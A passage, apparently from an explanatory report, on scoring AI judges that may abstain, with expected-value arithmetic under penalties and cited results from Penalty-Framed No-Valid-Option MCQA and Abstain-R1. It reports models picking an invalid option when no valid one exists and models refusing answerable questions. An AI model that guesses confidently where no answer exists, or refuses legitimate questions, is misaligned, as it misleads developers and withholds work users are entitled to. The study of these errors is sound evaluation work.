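With F = 1 this is 0.12, so the judge should make the claim. With F = 3 it is −0.76. If the judge's best guess has a 90 per cent chance of being right when the question does have an answer, guessing earns 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64 on average. With F = 3, a judge that can't abstain therefore does better to give a definite verdict, even though it thinks the question probably has no answer. If it can abstain for 0, it will, and the developer loses a correct finding but avoids an arbitrary verdict.

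Models may pick an option even when told that a wrong choice will be penalised. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the right option from multiple-choice questions, told the models that there might be no valid option, and stated a penalty of 1 for choosing an invalid one. On questions that each model had reliably solved in their original form, the models still picked a wrong option between 9.1 and 45.5 per cent of the time. A low rate of false "no determinate answer" verdicts doesn't by itself show that a judge is discerning, because a judge that always picks a side would never give that verdict.

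A milder penalty can increase both missed and false refusals. In *Abstain-R1*, lowering the penalty from 1 to 0.5 reduced correct refusals from 68.1 to 63.9 per cent and raised false refusals from 20.4 to 22.8 per cent. A developer therefore has to measure both kinds of error at each setting.
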